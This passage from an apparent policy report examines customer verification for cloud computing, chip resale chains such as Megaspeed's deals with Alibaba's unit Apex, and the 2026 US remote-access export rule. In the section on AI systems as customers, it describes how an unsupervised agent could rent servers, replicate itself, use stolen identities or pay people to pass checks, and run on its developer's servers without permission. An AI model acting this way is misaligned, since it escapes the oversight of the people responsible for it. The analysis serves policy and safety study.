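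Neither company appears to have published how many false customers its checks have turned away, so their effect on fraud is hard to judge. The September advisory listed OpenAI's GPT models among the targets, though it covered activity going back to late 2024, before the new requirement. It also described premium subscriptions that companies bought in bulk and shared among teams. A document check at sign-up does not prevent this sharing, because a real person can pass the check and then hand over the password.

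Banned customers often regain access quickly. In May 2026, Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Parks had done much the same five years earlier. Verification makes each replacement account more expensive, especially when a provider keeps a record of the documents, payment cards and devices that a banned customer used. But the added expense would have to be much larger to deter a company that expects to save months of research.

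### When the customer is an AI system

Egan and Heim worried in 2023 that an AI system might rent computing power to run copies of itself. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, now open accounts and buy services as part of ordinary work. An agent that uses its operator's cloud account poses no new identification problem, because the operator is the account holder and is responsible for what the agent does. The difficult case is an agent that acts without anyone's authority and has no person or company responsible for it.

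The UK's AI Security Institute measured the relevant skills in *RepliBench* (April 2025). The best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of the 20 on their hardest versions. Models could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass identity checks. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reported that success on its self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Those figures cover all the tasks, not just identity checks, and today's models are considerably more capable than those tested.

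An identity check might slow an agent down because it has no passport or face. It could still use stolen documents or pay a person to open the account. The provider's records would then lead to a real person who might know nothing about the agent except that it paid. Stricter checks also do not stop an agent that runs on its developer's own servers without permission, since it never applies to be a customer.

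Several researchers have proposed giving agents identifiers that lead to a responsible party. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests attaching an identifier to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up information about it, and an investigator could find whom to contact after an accident. An identifier for the model alone would be much less useful, because thousands of unrelated customers might be running the same model at once.

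*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI agent could be linked to a person. The proposal builds on the technology that already lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. The agent would carry three digital credentials: one for the user, one for the agent, and one that records what the user has authorised the agent to do. A cloud provider could then see, for example, that a named company had allowed this agent to rent up to eight chips for a week, and could refuse a request for 800.

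Agent identifiers would help honest companies, whose agents might otherwise spend too much or exceed their instructions. They would help less against a deceptive agent, which could pose as a human customer. Identifiers would therefore protect a provider only if it also checked customers who claimed to be people. A false customer could also obtain an agent credential in a false name, so an identifier is only as reliable as the identity check on the person behind it.

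### A few large customers or millions of small ones

Suppose a provider has ten million small customers, one in a thousand of whom is false. Its automated check catches 95 percent of the false customers and wrongly rejects 1 percent of the honest ones. These numbers are invented, but they would be good results for a cheap check. The provider would catch 9,500 false customers and miss 500. It would also reject 99,900 honest people, so only about 9 percent of its rejections would be correct. It would have to review the honest customers' appeals or lose their business.

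Now suppose the provider has 200 very large customers, two of whom are fronts. The same check would wrongly reject about two honest companies, and staff could correct those mistakes in an afternoon. They could also investigate all 200 customers thoroughly. At $20,000 each, the investigations would cost $4 million in total. Each would cost only about 0.06 percent of a $35 million contract, but the provider could not afford to spend that much on a customer who pays $20 a month.

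Checks therefore work better for a few large customers, as Egan and Heim assumed, but the advantage is smaller than this arithmetic implies, because the false customers among the 200 would be better funded than most fraudsters. A front that can pay $35 million can also afford real offices, experienced directors and good lawyers, so a check that catches 95 percent of ordinary fraudsters might catch far fewer of these. Asking where the money comes from and what the business does with so much computing would be more useful than examining its passports again, and Parks would have had trouble answering either question.

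For small accounts, identity checks are most useful alongside limits on what a new customer can do. A low quota and payment in advance restrict the damage a false customer can cause if the check misses them. Records of documents, cards and devices let the provider recognise the same person next time. These measures would not stop a sanctioned student from asking a chatbot a few questions through someone else's account. Stopping that would require checks that most customers would find intolerable.

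A large user can also try to pass as many small ones. A developer that needed 3,200 H100s for a ninety-day run of 10^25 FLOP could rent eight chips on each of 400 accounts. Each account might pass its own check. But all 400 would run at full power for three months and regularly exchange data with one another, so a provider that compared its accounts would have a fair chance of noticing.

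## Who is the customer when computing power is resold?

A developer that wants 3,200 chips can rent them from a reseller instead of hiding behind 400 small accounts. The reseller may be an honest business that passes the provider's checks in its own name.

Resale involves far more computing power than theft or fraud. Parks obtained $3.5 million of computing with false stories. Internal records of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, list about $13.3 billion of contracts, deposits, loans and other agreements from 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Some of these entries overlap and others may never have led to a delivery, so the total gives an idea of the sums involved but doesn't measure sales.

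### From the chip maker to the end user

NVIDIA sells most of its data-center chips through other companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. A long chain might look like this:

| Party | What it supplies | Whom it deals with | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Chips | Distributors, server builders, cloud partners | Who will rent the finished servers |
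| Server builder | Complete servers | The cloud operator | Which customers the operator has found |
| Data-center landlord | Space, power and cooling | The cloud operator | Who logs in to the servers |
| Cloud operator | Computing time | Direct customers, including resellers | Who rents from the reseller |
| Reseller | Smaller amounts of computing, often with support | End users or another reseller | Whether its customer is the real user |

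Many chains are shorter, since a cloud operator may own its building or rent directly to the end user. But each company still mainly investigates the next one in the chain, because that company owes it money. A Malaysian landlord's seven-year agreement with Megaspeed for 96 megawatts of data-center capacity, for example, required a $300 million bank guarantee. A landlord has good reason to study its tenant's finances, and its meters show how much power the servers draw, but it has no commercial reason to ask who is using them.

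Governments can have the same difficulty. In March 2025, Singapore was investigating possible fraud in the sale of servers that it thought contained NVIDIA chips. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) quotes the minister responsible, K. Shanmugam, as saying officials did not know for certain whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia or gone elsewhere. They had to ask Malaysia and the United States.

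Most resale is ordinary business. A university may prefer to rent sixteen chips from a local firm that installs the software and provides support. The firm can get a lower price from its supplier by committing to a thousand chips for three years, and it bears the loss if some go unused. It also has a legitimate reason to keep its customers' names from the supplier, which might otherwise offer to serve them directly. Secrecy about the end user is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, although it is just as useful to someone with something to hide.

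Suppose a cloud operator rents computing power to a reseller, which rents it to a software company, which lets a fourth firm train a model on it. Even if all of them keep accurate records, a regulator that starts with the operator has to make three requests, perhaps in three countries, to reach the firm that trained the model. One company with poor records, or one government unwilling to help, can end the search.

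### How Megaspeed grew

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas business of a Chinese gaming company. It took its present name in March 2023 and became an official NVIDIA cloud partner that November, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). In late 2023, its chief executive, Alice Huang, transferred her ownership to Swiftdata, another Singapore company.

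Megaspeed's main known customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to $474 million on June 18, according to corporate records that Bloomberg obtained (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Megaspeed's imports of NVIDIA chips began within a week. A person close to Alibaba described the payment as a deposit. Such deposits are standard among "neoclouds", young companies that specialise in renting out AI chips and often wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy any.

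Megaspeed's imports grew quickly, reaching at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware containing 136,000 chips by November 2025, according to Bloomberg's analysis of customs records, summarised in Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). More than half the chips were from the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. Megaspeed had become the largest buyer of NVIDIA hardware in Southeast Asia.

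Most of the servers came from Aivres, a California company. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) identifies Aivres as the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government put on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting the Chinese military. American companies need a licence to sell to Inspur, but lawyers told the newspaper that Aivres could buy the same chips freely because it was American. The supplier, as well as the customer, therefore had a possible Chinese connection.

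NVIDIA checked Megaspeed's ownership and concluded that the owner was a company based outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. Reporters who followed the ownership records found a shell company whose address was an accounting firm, where the staff did not know how to reach the shell company's owner. A human resources manager at Megaspeed told them that most of the directors were based in China and most of the clients were Chinese. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade, says that some of the ultimate owners may have Chinese ties.

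NVIDIA's answer did not settle who controlled Megaspeed, though it may have been correct on paper. Singapore's police later warned Huang for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over the server purchases.

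### From inquiry to blacklist

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring of chip sales turned up suspicious activity. That September, an American official visited the company's data center in Malaysia and found NVIDIA equipment still in boxes, The New York Times reported. Boxed equipment worries inspectors because a smuggler can show it during a visit and ship it elsewhere afterwards. But a fast-growing company may also have boxed servers because it bought them before it had enough electricity to run them.

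The U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) gives the official account of what followed. In May 2025 investigators asked NVIDIA for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, American agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site check in Singapore and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

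NVIDIA's "no sell" list may not have stopped its chips from reaching Megaspeed. Megaspeed's internal records include an order to Aivres for $804 million of NVIDIA's newest systems, dated July 2025, a month after NVIDIA listed Megaspeed. Customs records show another batch of Blackwell chips arriving in about November. Neither record proves that NVIDIA sold anything to Megaspeed after June, since Aivres or another server builder may already have had the chips. To cut off a customer, a chip maker that sells through intermediaries has to get them to refuse the customer too. NVIDIA said in late 2026 that it did not plan to sell to Aivres and was completing its review of the company.

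NVIDIA revealed little of this publicly. In October 2025 a spokesman said that staff had just visited Megaspeed, found no evidence of diversion, and seen "a small commercial cloud, like many other companies throughout the world". The company also confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, but did not explain why. The "no sell" decision became public more than a year later.

Accounts of the pause in the Commerce Department's Megaspeed inquiry differ. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes it to the Justice Department, which fits the official statement, since prosecutors often ask other agencies to hold back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, cites a New York Times report that the halt followed an intervention by NVIDIA's lawyer. Both accounts could be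 true. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into how much influence NVIDIA had over the investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List: Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, and four related companies in Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post on the published rule, explains that suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by US export rules, and that officials will normally refuse one. The listing can cut off new chips and American support, but it does not take back the chips Megaspeed already has.

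The rule cites a "significant risk" that the seven companies are or could become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users, but does not state that any diversion took place. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. When the listing took effect, no criminal charges against Megaspeed had been reported, and Singapore was still investigating the company and six people connected with it.

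### Were the chips shipped or rented?

People often confuse two suspicions about Megaspeed. One is that it smuggled restricted chips into China. The other is that it kept the chips in Southeast Asia and let Chinese companies use them over the internet. That arrangement was generally lawful until November 2026, provided nobody had bought the chips on a Chinese company's behalf.

The evidence for smuggling is incomplete. When NVIDIA's staff visited Megaspeed's data centers, they saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips, although customs records imply the company had imported more than 68,000. NVIDIA later said it had also inspected warehouses and identified "substantially" all the products, but it would not say whether the numbers matched. The other chips could have been in storage, since some of Megaspeed's planned Malaysian data centers were not due to open until 2026 and it may have had nowhere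 to run them. Storing them would still have been expensive, because the chips lose value every year.

Records from China add to the suspicion without settling it. Companies linked to Huang's family and associates listed as much as $270 million of AI servers there as security for loans, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026). One entry lists 1,024 chips with a combined speed of 989 petaflops. Each chip would therefore run at about one petaflop (10^15 FLOP per second), which is about the speed of an H100. But the H800, which NVIDIA designed for China, is equally fast in 16-bit arithmetic, and exporters could legally send it there until late 2023. The records do not show when the servers arrived or whether they contained chips barred from export.

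Other cases make large-scale smuggling plausible. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that US officials suspect a Thai company of helping to send billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, with Alibaba among the final customers. The Justice Department says 17 people have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations. Researchers can document much less from public records. C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, though it expects the true volume to be much higher.

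If agents counted all 136,000 of Megaspeed's chips and found every one in its proper place, they would clear the company of smuggling those chips but learn nothing about who was using them. To find that out, they would need the customer contracts, the login records and probably the customers' own records.

### What the contracts reveal about the customer

Some of those contracts are now public. Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals, which make it possible to compare what the company bought with what it promised its customers.

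In July 2025 Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ordered 249 computing modules from Aivres, built with NVIDIA's GB300 chips. A separate agreement with Apex, listed at $1.1 billion, promised 44,820 petaflops of extra computing capacity by the end of February 2026. NVIDIA's standard GB300 system is a cabinet of 72 chips that performs about 180 petaflops in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic:

249 cabinets × 180 petaflops = 44,820 petaflops

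The match is exact, so Speedmatrix almost certainly ordered the cabinets to fulfil the Apex agreement. Speedmatrix also ordered 2,248 servers with NVIDIA's H200 chips, and a $445 million agreement with Apex covers the same number of computing modules.

An entry from March 2025 records a refundable $2.12 billion deposit from Apex for 615 modules, or about $3.4 million each. The GB300 cabinets cost Speedmatrix about $3.8 million each, including a share of $136 million in extra components. The March deposit may have been for a cheaper model, but it seems to have covered most of the hardware's price. Apex had also taken security over Speedmatrix's equipment. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, found that this arrangement was still active in November 2026.

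A customer that advances most of the price, reserves the computing power for years and can claim the equipment after a default has much of what an owner has, but would not appear as an owner in a share register. This is a serious weakness in checks that cover only the reseller's ownership. However, a bank that finances an airline's aircraft also takes security over them, and nobody regards the bank as their operator.

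The amounts are large enough to matter under any current training threshold. The 249 cabinets alone are equivalent to about 45,000 H100s, which at 40 percent utilisation could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a little over two months.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the chips arrived or how they were used. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Reuters could not establish which transactions the companies completed. The records do not name the end users or show any hardware reaching China.

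Tracing the computing power to Alibaba might not identify the end user, because Alibaba is itself one of China's largest cloud companies. It could use the chips for its own Qwen models or rent them to others. Stanciuc (2026), in *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*, relays a New York Times report about a laboratory that Alibaba helped found and that has ties to China's military. Alibaba calls the report groundless. Alibaba's role in founding the laboratory would not show that the laboratory used Megaspeed's chips, but an American regulator would want to know whether it did, and only Alibaba's records could rule it out.

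### Other rentals by Chinese companies

Megaspeed is unusual for its size and the investigations, but other Chinese companies have made similar arrangements. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 of NVIDIA's B200 chips in Malaysia. According to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), Aivres would build the servers and sell them to Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, which would operate them for ByteDance's research and development.

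The $2.5 billion plan is for 36,000 chips. Aolani said at the time that it was operating hardware worth about $100 million, which would be roughly 1,400 chips at the price implied by the plan. If Aolani installs all 36,000, they will have the computing power of about 90,000 H100s, and ByteDance could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month at 40 percent utilisation.

This chain is easier to follow than Megaspeed's because the press has named the supplier, the operator and the user. But NVIDIA would find it just as hard to see from its own sales records, which would show chips going to Aivres in California. Two other rentals became public in late 2025. INF Tech, a Shanghai company, used chips in Indonesia through the telecommunications company Indosat, and Tencent used chips in Japan through Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved into AI data centers. In all these cases, a company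 outside China owned or operated the hardware and the Chinese company was a customer.

Chinese companies have also rented chips inside the United States. ByteDance rented some of NVIDIA's best chips from Oracle, and the state-owned carrier China Telecom sought a similar deal with other cloud providers, according to The Information. The chips never left the country, so the export controls on hardware did not apply. These were direct rentals, in which the American provider at least knew who its customer was.

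Smaller customers have gone through intermediaries. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained access to American cloud services, in some cases by buying it from Chinese firms. The evidence came from public tender documents, which Chinese public institutions, unlike private companies, have to issue when they make such purchases. An American provider in one of these chains might have the intermediary's name and correct billing details but no record of the university.

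The direct and indirect rentals call for different remedies. A government that objects to ByteDance's use of Oracle's chips can forbid Oracle to serve ByteDance, because Oracle knows its customer. Forbidding an American provider to serve a particular university does little if the university rents through an intermediary whose clients the provider does not know.

### The guidance of May 2026

The US government has required licences for some exports to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries since November 2023. Later changes left exporters unsure whether the requirement still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) on May 31 to clear up the confusion.

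Under the original requirement, an exporter needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The company's own location did not matter. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the new AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for exports worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new rule. Some exporters then asked whether the older requirement still applied.

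The Bureau answered that it had not. A shipment to Apex in Singapore would therefore have needed a licence even before the blacklisting. Liang (2026) reports in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* that Apex's parent companies are registered in the Cayman Islands. But the licence requirement depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, and Alibaba's are in China.

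A reseller is a harder case. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is Singaporean, Megaspeed is not a Chinese company's subsidiary, and having Chinese customers does not make it one under the guidance. But the requirement also applies when the chips are "for" a company headquartered in China. The guidance does not specify how large a deposit, or how exclusive a contract, would make a purchase by Megaspeed a purchase for Apex. Prosecutors might argue that an order exactly matching the computing capacity in a customer's contract was for that customer. Megaspeed could reply that it bought the cabinets for its own rental business and had prudently secured a customer first.

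The requirement is also limited to destinations outside the United States, so it would not have stopped NVIDIA from supplying Aivres in California. The Bureau told honest data-center operators that, "until further notice", the guidance did not oblige them to stop using chips they already had. The guidance therefore restricted sales to subsidiaries more clearly than rentals. A separate rule in November 2026 made many of those rentals subject to a licence.

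### Marketplaces for small amounts of computing

At the other end of the market, anyone with a suitable machine can become a cloud provider. On a GPU marketplace, owners of graphics processing units, the kind of chip NVIDIA makes for both AI and gaming, rent them to strangers through a website that handles the payments. Peer-to-peer networks work in much the same way but with less central control, and users often pay in cryptocurrency.

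An ordinary marketplace account typically requires an email address and advance payment. Some peer-to-peer networks require only a digital wallet, which may have no name attached. The machine's owner usually learns nothing reliable about the renter. An investigator who traces a hacking attempt to one of these machines may therefore find only someone who rents out a gaming computer at night. The marketplace may have a payment record, or just a wallet number.

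The machines limit what a renter can do. They sit in different homes and data centers, with slow connections between them, and their owners can switch them off. The owner may also be able to copy the model or data, which would deter a developer with valuable secrets. Marketplaces' advertised figures are an unreliable measure of usable capacity, since an owner may list the same machine on several sites and a listed machine may be switched off or already rented.

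Even so, some work needs little hardware. Fine-tuning a model the size of Covenant-72B the way its developers did would take eight H100s a little over three weeks, and a renter could find all eight in a single machine. A training run of 10^24 FLOP over ninety days needs about 320 H100s working together. These are much harder to assemble from strangers' machines, though the methods behind Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B are making it easier. For now, marketplaces are a far greater threat to rules that deny particular people access to computing power than to training thresholds.

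### How much computing do Chinese companies rent abroad?

Reported deals allow only a rough estimate of the computing power involved. Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips equal about 240,000 H100s, if half are Blackwell chips worth two and a half H100s each and the rest are worth one each. ByteDance's full plan with Aolani would add the equivalent of about 90,000 more. Together they would come to about 330,000 H100s, or about 2 percent of Epoch AI's count of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

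That sum includes chips in storage, chips Aolani had not yet installed, and any chips Megaspeed rented to customers outside China. It leaves out the Indosat and Datasection arrangements, direct rentals in the United States, and all undisclosed deals. The omissions could easily outweigh the overcount, so the true figure might be several times larger, but public evidence cannot confirm this.

Spending gives a partial check. Reuters reports that Apex alone paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. That would buy about 1,100 GB300 cabinets at the $3.8 million Speedmatrix paid for each, with the computing power of 200,000 H100s. So one Chinese company's deposits could have paid for most of what Megaspeed imported. At 40 percent utilisation, 200,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP about every two weeks.

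## What does the US remote-access rule of November 2026 change?

Most of these foreign rentals were lawful until November 19, 2026, when the US government began requiring licenses for the largest. The requirement comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning it took effect before public comment. It covers data centers outside the United States that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Under the rule, the bureau also expects chip sellers and data-center operators to find out who their customers are.

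### Why renting was not exporting

American export law controls hardware, software and technical information that leave the country. In January 2009 the Bureau advised that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not an export, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. A foreign customer who rented a machine received the results of the calculations but not the machine itself. The Bureau also held that foreigners could use software on American servers without an export taking place, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

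This position became awkward after 2022, because a Chinese company could not buy 10,000 H100s without a licence but could rent them in Malaysia. In May 2025 the Bureau warned that older controls on weapons and military intelligence might apply if a supplier knew that a Chinese customer was training a model for such purposes, but this did not affect ordinary commercial models. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the government was studying how Chinese developers rented NVIDIA's chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

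### When a supplier needs a licence

The November rule narrows the 2009 opinion but does not overturn it, so renting out computing time is still not an export in itself. The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a business to get a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows that they will go into a data center that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company from a listed country. The same requirement applies to re-exporting them from one foreign country to another and to transferring them within a country.

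The listed countries are China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and the others under a US arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. As under the May 2026 guidance, a company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

A controlled chip stays under US jurisdiction after it is sold, so the rule can apply to an operator that bought its chips years ago. Export law treats a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. If a Malaysian data center stops serving local banks and starts serving a large developer in Shanghai, it has made a transfer even though no machine has moved. Morrison Foerster explains that it makes no difference whether the company that holds the chips took part in the original sale. US law normally exempts a foreign product if its share of American parts is small enough, but the new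 provision removes that exemption, so building the chips into foreign-made servers does not avoid the duty.

The Bureau will consider applications case by case. This is more lenient than its approach to companies on the Entity List, such as Megaspeed, whose suppliers can expect a refusal.

Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for a company that needs new American chips every year, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants. The rule goes further than the May guidance, which did not cut off servicing for chips already in use, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted.

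An operator might also worry that applying for permission to continue would give officials evidence about its past operations. Morrison Foerster points out that the rule contains "contestable" assertions about the legality of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

The rule counts a volume as significant when it exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip speed in the January 2026 licensing rule. Because TPP takes account of bit length, a chip does not score higher merely by working faster on shorter numbers. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit equals:

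12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

At 40 percent utilisation, those chips could perform the following amount of computing in a year:

758 chips × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the European training-run threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about a tenth of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer that stayed below the limit would need more than ten years to complete a run as large as California's threshold. The rule therefore strictly limits frontier training, and the large deals described earlier far exceed the limit. The 44,820 petaflops that Megaspeed promised Apex in one agreement are about 60 times the limit, and ByteDance's full plan with Aolani is about 120 times the limit.

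Many smaller projects are still possible. With 758 H100s, a Chinese developer could match the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3 in about four months, or repeat the fine-tuning of Covenant-72B in about six hours.

TPP measures speed, regardless of how long the chips are used. On its face, the limit covers a customer that rents 800 H100s for an afternoon but not one that rents 700 for ten years. An operator can at least check whether the limit applies from the number of chips it has promised each customer, without waiting months for usage to accumulate. This avoids the problem Egan and Heim had with customers whose total usage nobody could know in advance.

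### Capacity spread over several sites

The limit of 12 million TPP applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit simply by dividing a customer's chips between two of its buildings. Two buildings with 700 H100s each would count together if the operator ran them as one system.

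However, the rule adds up computing by facility, not by user. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators in five countries. Every operator is below the limit, and none has a reason to know about the other four. At 40 percent utilisation, the 3,500 chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in under three months.

To train one model across the sites, the developer would have to connect them, and a regulator might argue that this makes them linked data centers. But low-communication training needs only occasional updates between sites, which may not be enough to turn five businesses into a unified whole. The link would also be the developer's work, and an operator that didn't know about it would lack the knowledge that triggers the licence duty. This method is much less practical for larger runs, because training with 10^26 FLOP in ninety days would take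 more than 40 operators, each just under the limit.

It is less clear how the rule treats several customers at one site. The Bureau's summary sometimes refers to computing for "companies" and sometimes for "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data center, they exceed the limit together but not individually. Applying the limit to all the companies together would stop a developer from posing as ten small customers, but it would make an operator turn away an innocent eighth start-up because of the seven it already had.

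Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the method of aggregation to be important subjects for public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. It advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves customers from listed countries. This could be a sensible way to comply because the duty covers chips going into a data center that serves such customers above the limit, and may not depend on which machines those customers use. The duty would also give operators a reason to keep each site just below 12 million TPP.

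### What counts as knowledge

As in the 2024 proposal, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and deliberate ignorance is no defence. For example, if an operator's customer pays from a bank in Shenzhen, logs in from Hangzhou and refuses to name its parent company, the operator could not defend itself by saying it never asked where the customer was based.

The Bureau's general guidance has long allowed exporters to rely on what their customers tell them, unless there are warning signs like these or a specific rule requires more. The November rule seems to require more. According to its summary, data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters "are required to perform robust due diligence on their customers". They must check for direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed countries.

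The summary treats these checks as part of complying with the licence requirement. An operator that skips them but has only Canadian customers has probably not supplied anyone unlawfully. If it turns out to have a large Chinese customer, the missing checks would be good evidence that it avoided learning the facts. An operator that made reasonable enquiries but was deceived by a convincing forgery would be in a much stronger position, even though the same user would have access to the chips.

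Officials also see less in advance than under the chip-licensing rule of January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under section 744.24, an operator that concludes it has no significant customers from listed countries might never apply for a licence under that provision, so officials would see its reasoning only if they investigated.

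Companies further up the supply chain also tend to know less about who will use the computing power. A data-center operator negotiates with its customers, but a chip maker may deal only with the company that builds the servers. Speedmatrix, the Megaspeed subsidiary whose order exactly matched its agreement with Apex, could hardly have denied knowing where the computing power would go. The server builder, Aivres, might also have needed a licence under the new rule, depending on what Speedmatrix told it and which questions it chose not to ask.

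### Difficult customers

The rule works best against a Chinese company that rents through a subsidiary that uses its own name. For example, an operator should be able to trace Apex's ownership to Alibaba, whatever the subsidiary's address.

The rule is harder to apply to resellers. It covers "direct or indirect access" and computing provided "to or for" a company from a listed country, so in principle a customer's customer counts. An operator that rents 2,000 H100s to a reseller therefore has to ask whether more than 758 of them will serve such companies. It can demand a list of the reseller's clients, or a promise in the contract not to supply Chinese ones, but it usually has no independent way to confirm either. If the reseller lies well, the operator lacks knowledge, and responsibility might fall on the reseller, since the duty extends to any "other party making the transfer". But an American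 agency would have to find the reseller and persuade another government to help.

The licence duty depends on the location of a company's headquarters or parent company, and a front company may have neither in China. For example, a company headquartered in Singapore whose only shareholder is a Chinese citizen living there has no parent company. An ownership check would reveal the shareholder, which would be a reason to ask more questions, but that fact alone does not appear to trigger the duty. The operator would need some indication that the company was renting the chips for a business in China, such as large advance payments from that business, and a careful front would route those payments through other companies first.

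The rule does little about stolen accounts. If the hypothetical thief who spent $100,000 a day worked for a Chinese developer, a restricted company would have obtained a significant volume of computing power without the operator knowing it was supplying one. The rule's due diligence concerns who owns the customer, which a theft does not change. A permitted customer that deliberately shares its login with a Chinese developer would also pass an ownership check. The law treats this as indirect access, but the operator would have to detect it from internet addresses, working hours or a sudden change in use.

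### The exception for recommendation systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. The Bureau reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. The exception could benefit a company like ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on such a system.

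Its weakness is that a customer can switch the same chips from training a recommendation system to training a language model within a day. Operators normally cannot read their customers' programs, so they would have to rely on the customer's word or infer the type of program from measurements of the chips. A customer could also run both kinds of program at once. If it rented 3,000 H100s and used 2,500 for recommendations, the remaining 500 would fall below the limit, but the operator would need evidence of how the customer divided them.

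This makes the exception harder to enforce than the headquarters test. A company's use of a cluster can change within minutes and may leave no record outside the company. Its parent rarely changes and is often listed in public records.

### Licences for five more countries

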